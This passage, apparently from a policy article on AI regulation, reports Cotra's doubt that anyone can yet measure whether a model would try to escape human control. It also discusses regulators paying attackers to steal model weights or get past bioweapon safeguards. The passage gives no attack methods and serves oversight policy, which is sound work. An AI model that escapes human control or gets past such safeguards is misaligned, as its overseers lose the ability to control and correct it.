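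Cotra doubts that the field is ready for formal verification. It has no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and companies' claims are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. She would first have companies and outside investigators produce far more concrete evidence. On this view, large rewards for a high alignment score would be premature, because companies would work on raising the score.

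Some other safety skills are easier to measure. A regulator can hire attackers to try to steal a model's weights, or to get past its safeguards against helping with biological weapons, and change the methods of attack each time. It could reasonably offer large rewards for good results on these tests now. But companies would then move staff toward the rewarded work, perhaps away from research on loss of control. If the regulator can't yet measure progress in that research, it could require a minimum amount of it and publish the results so that other scientists can judge their quality.
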